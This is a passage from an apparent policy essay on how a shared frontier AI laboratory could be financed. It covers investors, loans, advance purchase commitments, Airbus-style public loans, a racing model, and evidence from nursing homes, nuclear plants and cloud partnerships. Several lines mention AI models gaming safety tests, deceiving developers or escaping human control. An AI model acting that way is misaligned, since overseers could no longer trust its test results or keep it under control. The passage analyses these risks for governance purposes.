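Critics of open investment object that Bostrom's model determines who profits from the company and who appoints its directors but includes no method for keeping a very capable system under control. Shareholders who want returns may also press the company to release such a system early. If several such companies compete, each one's owners will worry about the others. Some critics also object that founders and early investors who helped start the AI race would become enormously rich, with a legal guarantee that nobody would take the money away.

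Bostrom replies that the technical problem would remain under any form of ownership, including a state laboratory or a treaty body. He argues that his model at least provides two chances to stop a dangerous release, because both the company and the host government must be willing to proceed, while a state laboratory provides only one. If governments allowed a single company to lead, it could also slow down without fear of being overtaken.

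The value of two vetoes depends on how independent they are. If each caught half of all dangerous releases and they failed for unrelated reasons, together they would catch three quarters. If the company and the government both relaxed their standards whenever a rival came close, the second veto would add almost nothing. A host government that taxes the company's profits and wants its models for the army would often share the company's reasons to hurry. Bostrom also admits that ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI advances very fast, and suggests placing government representatives inside the company or setting up a permanent oversight board. Most of the safety would come from those measures rather than from selling shares widely.

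On rewards, he answers that societies do not usually confiscate profits made under the existing rules. He thinks praise and blame are better responses to what the founders did, and that governments could still raise taxes on the very largest fortunes. This is a fair defence of past investors, but it does not remove the incentive for future ones. A founder who expects the law to protect a huge fortune has more reason to start another AI company, whatever people say about it.

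Some critics want to stop the development of AGI altogether, and Bostrom accepts that his model is the wrong choice for that goal. He offers it as a way to govern development and compares it with other ways. The disagreement is about whether governments could agree on a halt. He thinks researchers are more likely to make AI safe than governments are to shut it down. Someone who believes the reverse would have good reason to oppose wide ownership, because it gives pension funds, foreign states and millions of small investors a financial interest in continuing.

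A listed company has to disclose its plans, answer activist investors and explain every quarter why it gave up revenue. In discussing stock-market listings, Bostrom notes that giving up revenue is easier for a private company whose owners share its purpose. An AI laboratory that delayed a profitable model for six months of tests would need patient shareholders, and a company that sells shares to everyone cannot select them. It could protect the decision to delay by giving most of the votes to a few trusted people, as in the example of class C, but the foreign governments whose support Bostrom hopes to win would then own shares with almost no influence. Shareholders with investments across the whole economy might be more patient, since a disaster would damage everything else they own.

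## Loans and advance purchase contracts

Lenders usually get no vote in the organisation they lend to. They are owed their money back with interest, and they gain nothing more if the laboratory becomes very valuable, so they have little reason to urge it to take risks. But loan payments fall due on fixed dates, so a laboratory that stops selling a model for safety reasons still owes the same amount.

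### How project finance works

A bank is more willing to lend billions to a new organisation if customers have already promised to pay, and will rarely lend that much on the strength of its plan alone. Project finance, a common way to fund power stations, pipelines and toll roads, relies on customers' promises of this kind.

The founders of a power station, for example, set up a separate company that owns only the station and its contracts. They buy its shares, which might cover 30 per cent of the cost. The company then signs contracts with a builder at an agreed price, with a fuel supplier, and with an electricity company that will buy the power for, say, 20 years. Banks estimate the income from these contracts and lend the other 70 per cent. When the station opens, its income covers running costs first, then interest and repayments, then a reserve, and the founders receive whatever remains.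 If the company fails, the banks can take over the station and its contracts, but they usually have no claim on the founders' other property.

Because the banks depend on a single source of income, they set strict conditions. The company's income after running costs must exceed the year's loan payments by a margin, often between 20 and 40 per cent. The company may also need the banks' permission to change its budget or amend a contract. The banks otherwise have little influence while the project is doing well. If income drops slightly below the required level, they can stop dividends. If it drops further, they can demand immediate repayment or replace the management.

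Borrowing against forecast income works badly when the forecasts are wrong. Eurotunnel, which built the rail tunnel between Britain and France, stopped paying interest on most of its debt in 1995, about a year after the tunnel opened, because construction had cost far more than planned and early income was too low. An AI laboratory's income is harder to forecast than a tunnel's, and it might have to replace its chips before it had repaid a five-year loan. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a white paper from Oxford, describes commercial loans as becoming prominent late, when developers link mature systems together or export them to new sectors, but a new frontier laboratory would need them much earlier.

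### The Global Public Benefit AI Lab

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposes a frontier laboratory funded mainly through project finance. Member states would control the laboratory, and AI companies would help to run it. It would raise at least $15 billion, mostly from sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private international finance. Non-voting shares would limit the investors' influence. States and companies would sign contracts in advance to license or buy the technology, and the laboratory would also rent out infrastructure and sell certificates of compliance.

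Participating AI companies would contribute staff, expertise and some of their intellectual property. In return, they would receive a share of the revenue and permanent access to the laboratory's technology. The first seven states and companies to join would also get temporary economic advantages and extra influence over decisions.

These privileges undermine the purpose of the non-voting shares. A pension fund, probably one of the more patient backers, would have no vote. An AI company among the first seven would have a share of the revenue and special influence, although it has the most to gain from an early release. The plan also offers "decision-making influence" to early private investors, from whom it sought $50,000 to $300,000 each.

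The laboratory made little progress. In the spring of 2024 its founder, Guerreschi, reported in *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger* that seven states and three of the five leading American AI companies had shown some interest, but only one small state had agreed to take part. He postponed the founding summit he had planned for June. The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* later gave the new date as 28 and 29 November 2024.

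Guerreschi's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* explained that a new body, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, had then taken over the initiative. The original Baruch Plan was a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. An early funding appeal, Guerreschi's *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, still listed the laboratory as one of three parts of the plan, and raised no money. Around the end of 2025, the coalition stopped seeking support from states in general and began trying to persuade the people who shape President Trump's AI policy, in the hope of a treaty between the United States and China. The coalition's current appeal does not mention the laboratory. The coalition has spent about $70,000 in grants and runs on about $7,500 a month.

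The failure is weak evidence about whether lenders would accept such a project. Banks would have wanted to see the states' purchase contracts first, and there were almost no states to sign them.

### Independence in three to four years

According to the plan, $15 billion would make the laboratory financially independent within three to four years, and this sum would have to grow five- to tenfold every year for the laboratory to stay at the frontier, unless much more efficient AI designs appeared. The table compares these rates with the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Abecassis and colleagues project for the cost of the leading training run.

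| Years after the start | Growing 2.4-fold, $ billion | Growing fivefold, $ billion | Growing tenfold, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 36 | 75 | 150 |
| 2 | 86 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 207 | 1,875 | 15,000 |

The two claims are hard to reconcile. An independent laboratory would have to pay for its own growth, so after three years its customers would need to supply between $1.9 trillion and $15 trillion. The higher figure is about half of annual US GDP. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative reported talks with four African and South American states whose sovereign wealth funds held $130 billion in total. The first $15 billion would have used more than a tenth of that, and the next year's budget would have used more than half.

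The forecast behind the growth rate was also wrong. The plan expected training runs to cost about $10 billion by 2025, but Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the most expensive run that year cost $0.5 billion. Slower growth makes the laboratory more affordable, but even at 2.4-fold annual growth it would need fourteen times its original budget after three years. Independence would be realistic only for a laboratory that did not try to keep up with the frontier.

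### What a six-month pause does to a loan

Suppose that a laboratory costs $15 billion and borrows 70 per cent of that, or $10.5 billion, at 8 per cent interest over five years. Equal yearly instalments would each be 10.5 × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻⁵), or about $2.63 billion. Suppose also that the lenders require yearly income, after running costs, to be at least 1.3 times the instalment, or $3.42 billion, and that the laboratory earns exactly this much.

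The laboratory then finds a dangerous flaw in its model and stops selling it for six months. If its income for the year halves to $1.71 billion, it is $0.92 billion short of the instalment and defaults. It would default after any pause longer than about 2.8 months, because the required margin is only 23 per cent of a year's income. To get through a six-month pause without defaulting, it would need a normal annual income of twice the instalment. At its existing income, that would have limited the loan to about $6.8 billion, or 46 per cent of the cost.

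This example is somewhat optimistic, because staff and electricity still cost money during a pause. With running costs of $2 billion a year, the laboratory would normally need sales of $5.42 billion. If sales halved, only $0.71 billion would be left for the lenders, a shortfall of $1.92 billion.

The table uses the simpler case, in which income after running costs halves, to compare three ways of avoiding default.

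| Protection | Money for lenders in the year of the pause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.71 billion | Default, with $0.92 billion missing |
| A reserve of six months' payments | $3.02 billion | Full payment, with $0.39 billion left in the reserve |
| A repayment holiday | $1.71 billion | No default, but $1.16 billion to pay three years later |
| States pay for availability, covering 54% of normal income | $2.63 billion | Full payment, with nothing left over |

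A reserve is the simplest protection, but the laboratory has to raise an extra $1.31 billion at the start and leave it in the bank. Refilling the reserve after a pause would take about 14 months of normal income, so a second flaw soon afterwards could still ruin the laboratory. In the less optimistic case, the gap would be $1.92 billion, which is more than the full reserve.

If the laboratory took a repayment holiday, the lenders would add the unpaid $0.92 billion to the debt, with interest. They would probably charge a higher rate for offering the option. They would also want an independent body to declare the pause, because a laboratory with poor sales might otherwise claim a safety problem to postpone repayment.

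Governments often use availability payments in contracts for roads and hospitals, paying a company to keep the facility open however many people use it. The usual contract would not help here, because the government pays less when the facility is closed, and holding back a model for safety reasons would count as a closure. The states would instead have to pay for the laboratory's staff and machines to be ready for work, whether or not it had a model on sale.

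Under all three arrangements, the lenders would also have to waive the 1.3 condition for that year. The availability payments would come to about $1.84 billion a year, or $9.2 billion over the life of the loan. A finance minister might reasonably ask why the states should guarantee most of a commercial loan instead of lending the money themselves. If the states could borrow at 4 per cent and lent at the same rate, the yearly instalment would fall to about $2.36 billion, and the states could postpone it without asking a bank.

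### A promise to buy: the pneumococcal vaccine

States can also promise to buy a product before it exists. The best-known test is the advance market commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. According to NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations*, pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries when five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the commitment in 2007.

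The pledge addressed what economists call a hold-up problem. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, a buyer can demand a price that barely covers production, and the company will accept it rather than sell nothing. A company that expects this will not build the factory. The donors therefore fixed the terms in advance. Manufacturers agreed to charge poor countries no more than $3.50 a dose, and the donors added $3.50 for the first 21 per cent of the doses in each contract. At that rate, $1.5 billion would subsidise about 430 million doses. The donors paid only for vaccines that met World Health Organization criteria.

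*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance behind the programme, says that poor countries introduced the vaccine about a year after rich ones, compared with the typical ten years. These results include children whom donors might have reached by buying vaccines in the ordinary way.

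The price was also disputed. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that the negotiators knew too little about the manufacturers' costs and probably agreed to pay too much. It noted that Pfizer and GSK had cut their prices by only about 15 per cent in ten years. The lowest price fell to $2.00 in 2020, the year a third manufacturer joined. That suggests competition lowered the price more than the contract did, and a single shared laboratory would have no competitors for its contract.

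A similar promise for AI might be to pay $1.5 billion for the first model that passes a set of reliability tests. If the offer did not expire, a cautious six-month delay would cost the laboratory about $57 million at 8 per cent interest, far less than the gap in the loan example. But the laboratory would receive nothing until it succeeded, so it would still need someone to fund the research.

Defining success would also be harder. Vaccine trials count infections or measure antibodies, and the WHO already had a procedure for approving the results. As Janků and colleagues argue, AI has no comparable science of safety, and a laboratory with $1.5 billion at stake might train its model to pass the tests rather than to be reliable. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) found that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to being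 finished. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in America since 2000, so the donors mainly needed companies to adapt it and build factories. Nobody yet knows how to build a very capable AI system that is provably reliable. For now, governments could more sensibly promise to buy narrower products, such as a tool that detects when a model is deceiving its users.

### Loans repaid from sales: Airbus

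Airbus received government money on terms between a grant and a bank loan. France and Germany founded it in 1970 to compete with the American aircraft makers, and Spain and Britain joined later. The governments lent part of the cost of developing each new aircraft, and Airbus and its partner companies repaid the loans mainly through a charge on each aircraft delivered. The governments made a profit if the aircraft sold well and lost some of their money if it did not, but they did not take over the factory when that happened. In 1992 Europe and the United States agreed to limit such loans to a third of an aircraft's development cost and require repayment within 17 years.

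Governments recovered more of their loans to Airbus when the aircraft sold well. Britain lent £250 million in 1984 for the A320, one of the best-selling airliners in history, and has received back more than it lent. Germany lent €942 million for the A380. Airbus sold only about 250 A380s and had repaid roughly a third of the German loan when it announced in 2019 that production would end. That year the World Trade Organization allowed the United States to impose tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of European goods a year, because the governments had lent to Airbus on better terms than a commercial lender would offer.

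Such a loan would suit a laboratory that may have to pause. In the earlier example, the states could lend the $10.5 billion and take 77 per cent of the laboratory's income after running costs instead of a fixed instalment. They would receive the same $2.63 billion in a normal year but $1.31 billion in the year of the pause, and the laboratory would not default. Taxpayers would bear the cost of the delay, which is fair if the public also benefits from the caution.

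Regulators, not the loans, made Airbus's aircraft safe, by refusing to let any manufacturer's aircraft carry passengers without a certificate. Airbus could accept a long delay for tests partly because Boeing had to pass similar ones.

### An Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" for countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain. Each country would choose a national partner, such as a company like Mistral in France or a public laboratory like RIKEN in Japan. The partners would train models together, share compute and sell access under one brand. Each would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly aircraft that Airbus builds.

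Tan and colleagues suggest that ten people could build the company's first product from existing open models in three months, with about $150,000 of computing time. They propose that the company begin with only a few laboratories, avoid permanent national quotas, and agree in advance on milestones and an orderly closure if it misses them. These are sensible lessons from ITER and similar projects. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) reports that its team is incubating the idea.

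The comparison with Airbus is weaker on demand and on time. In the 1960s, aircraft makers sold to a small number of airlines and armed forces, many of which belonged to governments that could guarantee orders. AI has hundreds of millions of users. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that governments must focus on supply, by funding compute, talent and models. This makes their suggestion of advance market commitments less promising, although governments could still promise to use the models in their own public services.

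Airbus also had decades to succeed. It first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it was founded. An aircraft design can sell for a generation, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Governments could wait for Airbus to repay their loans for the A320 because it kept selling the aircraft, but a laboratory would have to repay most of a model's cost within a year or two, or add the unpaid balance to the loan for the next model.

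As an alternative, Tan and colleagues suggest that national partners could operate like water or electricity companies. A regulator would let them earn a fixed return on their clusters and research facilities, and recover the cost over two or three years. With $15 billion of equipment, an assumed return of 8 per cent and a three-year recovery period, a partner could charge customers $6.2 billion plus running costs in the first year. A small charge on revenue would fund independent safety audits. The owners would have less reason to rush a model to market, because their profit would depend on what they had built rather than on how much they sold, but they would have a reason to build more data centres than they needed.

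In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) uses the same comparison for a much larger project. He estimates that a coalition of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier, including up to $300 billion for chips and data centres. In his "Airbus model", the public would take the early risk and own the resulting laboratory, and governments could later sell some of their shares. Most of the money would have to come from treasuries, and Leicht doubts that they will provide it. Commercial loans could not replace this public funding. If the project borrowed 70 per cent of the total on the terms of the earlier example, it would owe about $88 billion a year when Leicht expects it to need subsidies.

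### Would enough buyers pay for reliable AI?

Some large companies already choose AI suppliers partly for trust. In May 2026 Airbus signed a partnership with Mistral to use AI in its civil and military work, under strict requirements for security and sovereignty (Airbus, 2026). *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the plan by Abecassis and colleagues, argues that many valuable industries want systems they can audit. Ordinary consumers seem less interested. According to Tan and colleagues, ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world market for consumer chatbots in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent even in France.

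The laboratory in the loan example would need sales of $5.42 billion a year. Twenty states could provide this by paying $271 million each, but each would then pay more every year than the roughly $215 million that Canada and Germany together promised LawZero in total. Alternatively, 54 companies and ministries could each pay $100 million a year. There may be that many large manufacturers, banks and defence ministries with such budgets, but Mistral and the American companies would compete for them.

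These customers also mean different things by reliability. Some want a supplier that no foreign government can cut off. Leicht wrote his essay just after the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model. Such a shutdown could persuade European ministries to pay for an alternative. But a European laboratory could meet that demand without doing more safety research than its rivals.

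Other customers want a model that makes few mistakes in their own work, and a company that designs aircraft would pay well for one. Sales would not cover research into whether future models might escape human control, so the laboratory would still need grants or contributions from states for this research. Governments could reduce this need by writing safety tests into their purchase contracts, as the vaccine donors did with the WHO's criteria, and by paying for the tests separately so that the testers would still have an income if a model failed.

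## How backers' interests conflict with safety decisions

A laboratory that builds AI models will eventually have to choose between releasing a model now and testing it for longer. Its backers may disagree about this even if they all believe the same forecasts, because they would lose different amounts from a delay and face different shares of the harm it might prevent.

### Release now or test longer

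Suppose a laboratory has finished a model, and six more months of tests would cost its owners $200 million in wages and lost sales. The model could cause $500 billion of harm, for example by helping criminals shut down power grids, and the tests would cut the chance of this from 2 to 1 per cent. On average, the tests would save the world 1 per cent of $500 billion, or $5 billion, 25 times their cost.

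Now suppose that a single investor owns the laboratory and that its $1 billion stake would become worthless if the harm occurred. Company law normally limits an investor's loss to its stake, so the tests would save this owner only $10 million in expectation. They would cost it $200 million, so it would release the model without them. Even tests that removed the whole danger would save it only $20 million in expectation.

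A pension fund with 5 per cent of the laboratory might decide differently, because it also owns shares, bonds and buildings worldwide. If it bore 1 per cent of the world's losses, waiting would cost it $10 million and save it $50 million.

| Who decides | Cost of waiting, $ million | Expected saving, $ million | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner with a $1 billion stake | 200 | 10 | Release |
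| Fund with 5% of the laboratory and 1% of the world's losses | 10 | 50 | Wait |
| Fund with 5% of the laboratory and 0.1% of the world's losses | 10 | 5 | Release |
| The world as a whole | 200 | 5,000 | Wait |

A fund gains from waiting if its share of the world's losses is more than a twenty-fifth of its share of the laboratory. A fund with 5 per cent of the laboratory would have to bear more than 0.2 per cent of the world's losses, and very few funds are large enough for that. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, but much of the harm would fall on people's health, homes and wages rather than on companies. A small fund can still gain from waiting if it holds the laboratory only in proportion to its other investments. An investor with an equal percentage of every company, including the laboratory, would gain from waiting as long as companies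 bore more than 4 per cent of the harm.

Broadly invested funds are among the investors with the most reason to wait, which is an argument for selling them shares and letting them vote. The Global Public Benefit AI Lab would have given its pension funds non-voting shares.

### What the model leaves out

The sole owner's choice depends on the laboratory's value as well as the danger. If the stake were worth $20 billion instead of $1 billion, the tests would save the owner $200 million, just enough to cover their cost. Owners of a very valuable company therefore have more reason to be careful, unless the cost of delay rises in proportion to the company's value. It often does, because a company with more customers loses more sales.

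Liability law could make owners bear more of the harm, but a laboratory worth $1 billion cannot pay $500 billion in damages. Compulsory insurance would help. If an insurer charged exactly the expected cost of $19 billion of cover, the tests would cut the premium by $190 million and the sole owner would break even. That sum is not absurd, since American nuclear operators together provide about $16 billion of cover for an accident, but insurers have decades of data on reactors and very little on frontier models.

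The model also includes only the owners' cost of waiting. Users might lose out too, for example if a medicine arrives six months later. Waiting would no longer benefit the world overall if the delay cost users more than $4.8 billion.

Nobody would know the probabilities either. The tests are worth $200 million to the world if they cut the chance of harm by as little as 0.04 percentage points, so the world should pay for them even if they are probably useless. Owners who want to release can honestly choose a lower estimate of the danger, since the evidence is consistent with a wide range. A fund's managers may also not act in the fund's interest, because a vote to wait visibly reduces that year's return, while nothing goes wrong 98 times out of 100 if they vote to release.

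Some harms from AI could kill investors along with everyone else. Investors who take that possibility seriously have a reason beyond money to care about safety, which is probably why some people who fund AI companies also fund safety research.

### When a rival may release first

The case for waiting is weaker when a rival might release first. Suppose the danger comes from whichever laboratory releases first, and a rival has an 80 per cent chance of releasing an equally risky model during the six months. Waiting then prevents harm in only 20 per cent of cases. The pension fund's expected saving falls from $50 million to $10 million, which is what the delay costs it, although the world would still gain $1 billion.

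*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in the journal AI & Society in 2016) models how far rivals might push one another in this way. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A large μ means that ability matters much more than risk-taking.

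A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins one time in n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team also loses ε/n, because the cut adds a risk of ε in the one case in n that it would have won anyway. These balance at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety.

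The table applies this formula to five rival laboratories, with μ = 1. In the model, a lone laboratory has no reason to cut safety because it has no competitors.

| What happens to the five | Teams left | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared laboratory joins the race | 6 | 83% | 67% |
| Nothing | 5 | 80% | 60% |
| Three merge into a shared laboratory | 3 | 67% | 33% |
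| Four merge | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| All merge | 1 | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are not forecasts, but their direction suggests that a shared laboratory reduces the danger if it replaces competitors and slightly increases it if it becomes another one. Most plans for a frontier laboratory without a ban on rivals, including those for Europe and the middle powers, would put it in the top row. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is usually the most useful way to change how many there are.

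Their most surprising result is that disaster can be more likely when teams know more about ability. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's ability, 56 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a close second has to match its rival's risks. The leader's level of safety is then its lead divided by the enmity. Merging the best teams could have a benefit that the table does not show, since the merged laboratory might have a large enough lead to choose full safety.

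Having more teams is occasionally safer. If each team knows only its own ability, μ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 0.5 per cent with five teams and 2.1 per cent with two. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

The model assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it wants to. Nobody knows how to do this for very capable AI, so even a laboratory without rivals would carry some risk. It would still have owners who want income, ministers who want results before an election, and perhaps loans to repay. Removing rivals takes away only one reason to hurry, though probably the largest. Companies have cited competition when they weakened their safety pledges.

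Ownership can also change enmity. An investor with equal stakes in two rivals cares little which one wins, so its enmity, e, is close to zero. The broadly invested fund therefore has two reasons to favour caution. Competition authorities dislike such common ownership because the same indifference can lead to higher prices.

### Should a defensive laboratory make a profit?

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposed laboratories that would build safe AI to defend people against AI systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a human gave them those goals. Several democracies would each host a laboratory, run as an independent non-profit with mostly public money. An international body would coordinate the laboratories, set safety standards and perhaps pool their compute.

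Bengio concedes that a company could probably raise money faster and from more sources, but he objects that its investors would expect rising revenue and market share. The company would then keep its discoveries from other laboratories, which would slow work on defences and might leave one organisation far ahead of the rest. Investors would also influence what it built. An AI that cannot act on its own is safer, he argues, but has far fewer commercial uses, so a company that chose it would give up the market for chatbots and robots.

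Bengio is almost as wary of governments, which might use the research for military or economic dominance or against political opponents at home. He proposes that the member countries negotiate the funding together and forbid such uses in the laboratories' rules. LawZero, the non-profit he founded two years later, follows much of this plan.

Bengio wants several laboratories, although in the racing model more teams usually mean more danger. His laboratories would share their progress and a single mission, so their enmity would be low. In the model, with five teams that all know one another's abilities and μ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance of disaster from 83 to 22 per cent. One careful laboratory would still be safer, but Bengio accepts some competition because he fears what would happen if a single laboratory failed or fell under the control of one government.

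Supporters of commercial safety work reply that customers give better feedback than donors. A company whose product fails loses customers within weeks, while a non-profit may wait a year for a funding decision from people who never use its work. Cybersecurity grew into a large industry through this kind of feedback once break-ins became expensive. Non-profits also depend on few donors. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety in 2022 before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Profits could provide a larger and steadier sum. If the laboratory in the earlier loan example spent a tenth of its $5.42 billion in sales on safety research, that would cover nearly 60 per cent of the safety laboratory's cost.

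The argument about feedback holds where customers can see the fault. A bank soon notices when a model gets its sums wrong, but it can't tell whether the model would deceive its developers under other conditions, so it wouldn't leave over that. Fast feedback from the bank would then make the company better at fixing visible errors when it needs to get better at preventing deception. Profits pay for safety research only if the owners choose to spend them on it, and in the release-or-wait example a profit-seeking owner turned down tests worth 25 times their price.

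A shared laboratory could divide its work, selling tools that customers can judge for themselves, such as software that finds security flaws, through a company with investors. Bengio's case is much stronger for research on whether future systems might escape control, which may produce findings that investors would not welcome.

### Nursing homes after private equity purchases

Private equity funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened when such funds bought American nursing homes. The data cover about 12,400 homes from 2000 to 2017, including 1,674 that the funds bought in 128 deals. The study followed 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance for older people.

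Gupta and colleagues first compared changes at each home after a private equity firm bought it with changes at other homes over the same years. The chance that a patient died during the stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, about 2 per cent of the average. But the new owners also took in healthier patients, which could hide a decline in care. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so the researchers then treated distance as a nearly random influence on where patients went. They compared patients who went to a private equity home because it was the closest with similar patients who lived nearer to another home. By this method, deaths rose by 11 per cent, roughly one or two more for every hundred patients. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10 per cent rise and 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

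Staffing may explain part of the increase. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, and the sickest patients seem to have done no worse. The homes' quality ratings fell, most where public money made up a large part of income. Interest payments more than tripled.

The 11 per cent estimate depends on the distance method and is much higher than the 2 per cent figure. Gupta and colleagues also could not fully rule out that the funds chose unusual homes. Other researchers found less harm. A study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence that quality fell, though it did not look at deaths. Another study found that private equity owners increased nursing staff where homes faced strong competition and cut it where they did not.

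All the homes in the study were run for profit before and after the sales, so the study compares one kind of investor with another. It suggests that owners who have heavy debts and plan to sell soon can do more damage than ordinary private owners. A shared laboratory that needs private money should consider how long its investors plan to stay.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

American nuclear power provides evidence for the other side. Until the late 1990s, most reactors belonged to utilities whose prices regulators set to cover their costs. Then about half the reactors passed to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that changed hands with those that did not, to control for nationwide trends.

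She found that safety improved after the sales, or at least did not get worse. The sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious penalties from the regulator, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The plants also produced more electricity. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* reports that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percentage point rise in operating efficiency.

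Hausman thinks both changes had the same cause. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner loses a lot of profit whenever it stops. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs loses $720,000 each day it is shut down. An owner that sells at market prices bears this loss, so it has more reason to maintain the plant well than a utility that could pass its costs on to customers.

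Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of the analysis after correcting what they considered errors in its data and method. The effect on emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their result suggests that the sales had little effect on emergency shutdowns, not that they increased them.

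Neither side could measure the risk of a meltdown, the harm that matters most. Hausman assumes that a plant with fewer small incidents is also less likely to have a disaster. She warns that owners do not bear the full cost of a disaster, because the law limits their liability, and that they may skip repairs at a plant about to close. Her explanation also depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, which could otherwise keep running and earning money.

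Case studies of other industries support this caution. In *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a report for the American nuclear regulator, Bier, Joosten and colleagues (2001) studied American airlines and railways and British nuclear power. They concluded that a deregulated industry can still have a reasonable safety record, especially where safe operation is also productive. But they found some damage to safety in all three, with causes including financial pressure, job cuts, mergers and greater use of contractors.

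The nuclear owners lost money when something went wrong, and inspectors could see the problem. In a nursing home, a patient's family may not be able to tell whether poor care or old age caused a decline, and the public insurer pays either way. An AI laboratory would resemble the reactor for faults that stop its service or that customers can see. It would be closer to the nursing home for hidden faults and rare disasters, unless its members gave inspectors access to the models and the power to take one out of use. Inspectors could then withdraw an unsafe model before it harmed anyone, and the investors would lose money as a result.

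### Cloud and chip companies

Some backers expect to earn more from selling to the laboratory than from their shares in it. In January 2025, the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, published a staff report on three such partnerships. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, for a total of more than $20 billion. All three cloud companies also develop their own AI models.

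Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships* describes circular spending, one of the practices that worried the commission. An AI company that does this spends an investor's money on that investor's own services. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a laboratory, which spends $800 million of it on the cloud company's computing. If the cloud company keeps 40 cents of every dollar after its own costs, it recovers $320 million. Its stake worth $1 billion has then cost it $680 million, so it can outbid a pension fund for the same shares.

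The supplier also loses more from a delay. An investor might own 10 per cent of a $20 billion laboratory that faces the same choice between release and tests. As a shareholder, it would both lose and save $20 million by waiting, so it would have no strong preference. If it also supplied the computing that customers would use to run the model, and the delay cost it $300 million of sales, it would lose another $120 million of profit. It would then prefer release even if its other businesses would bear 1 per cent of the world's losses from a disaster.

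A supplier can press its view without a vote. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and he returned to OpenAI within five days. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned that such partnerships can lock AI companies in and deprive start-ups of things they need. Commissioner Ferguson's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025) accepts only part of the FTC staff's analysis.

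The partnerships have since grown and overlapped. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed systems built on Nvidia's chips. Two months later Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The same suppliers thus have an interest in both rivals. They may care less about which one wins, but they earn more if both keep expanding.

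AMD's role in the European Future AI Initiative since December 2026 raises a similar question on a smaller scale. A shared laboratory could reduce its dependence on any one supplier by buying chips from at least two and by refusing any investment that obliges it to spend the money with the investor. Using two kinds of chip takes more engineering time, because software written for one often runs poorly on the other.

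### Rival AI companies

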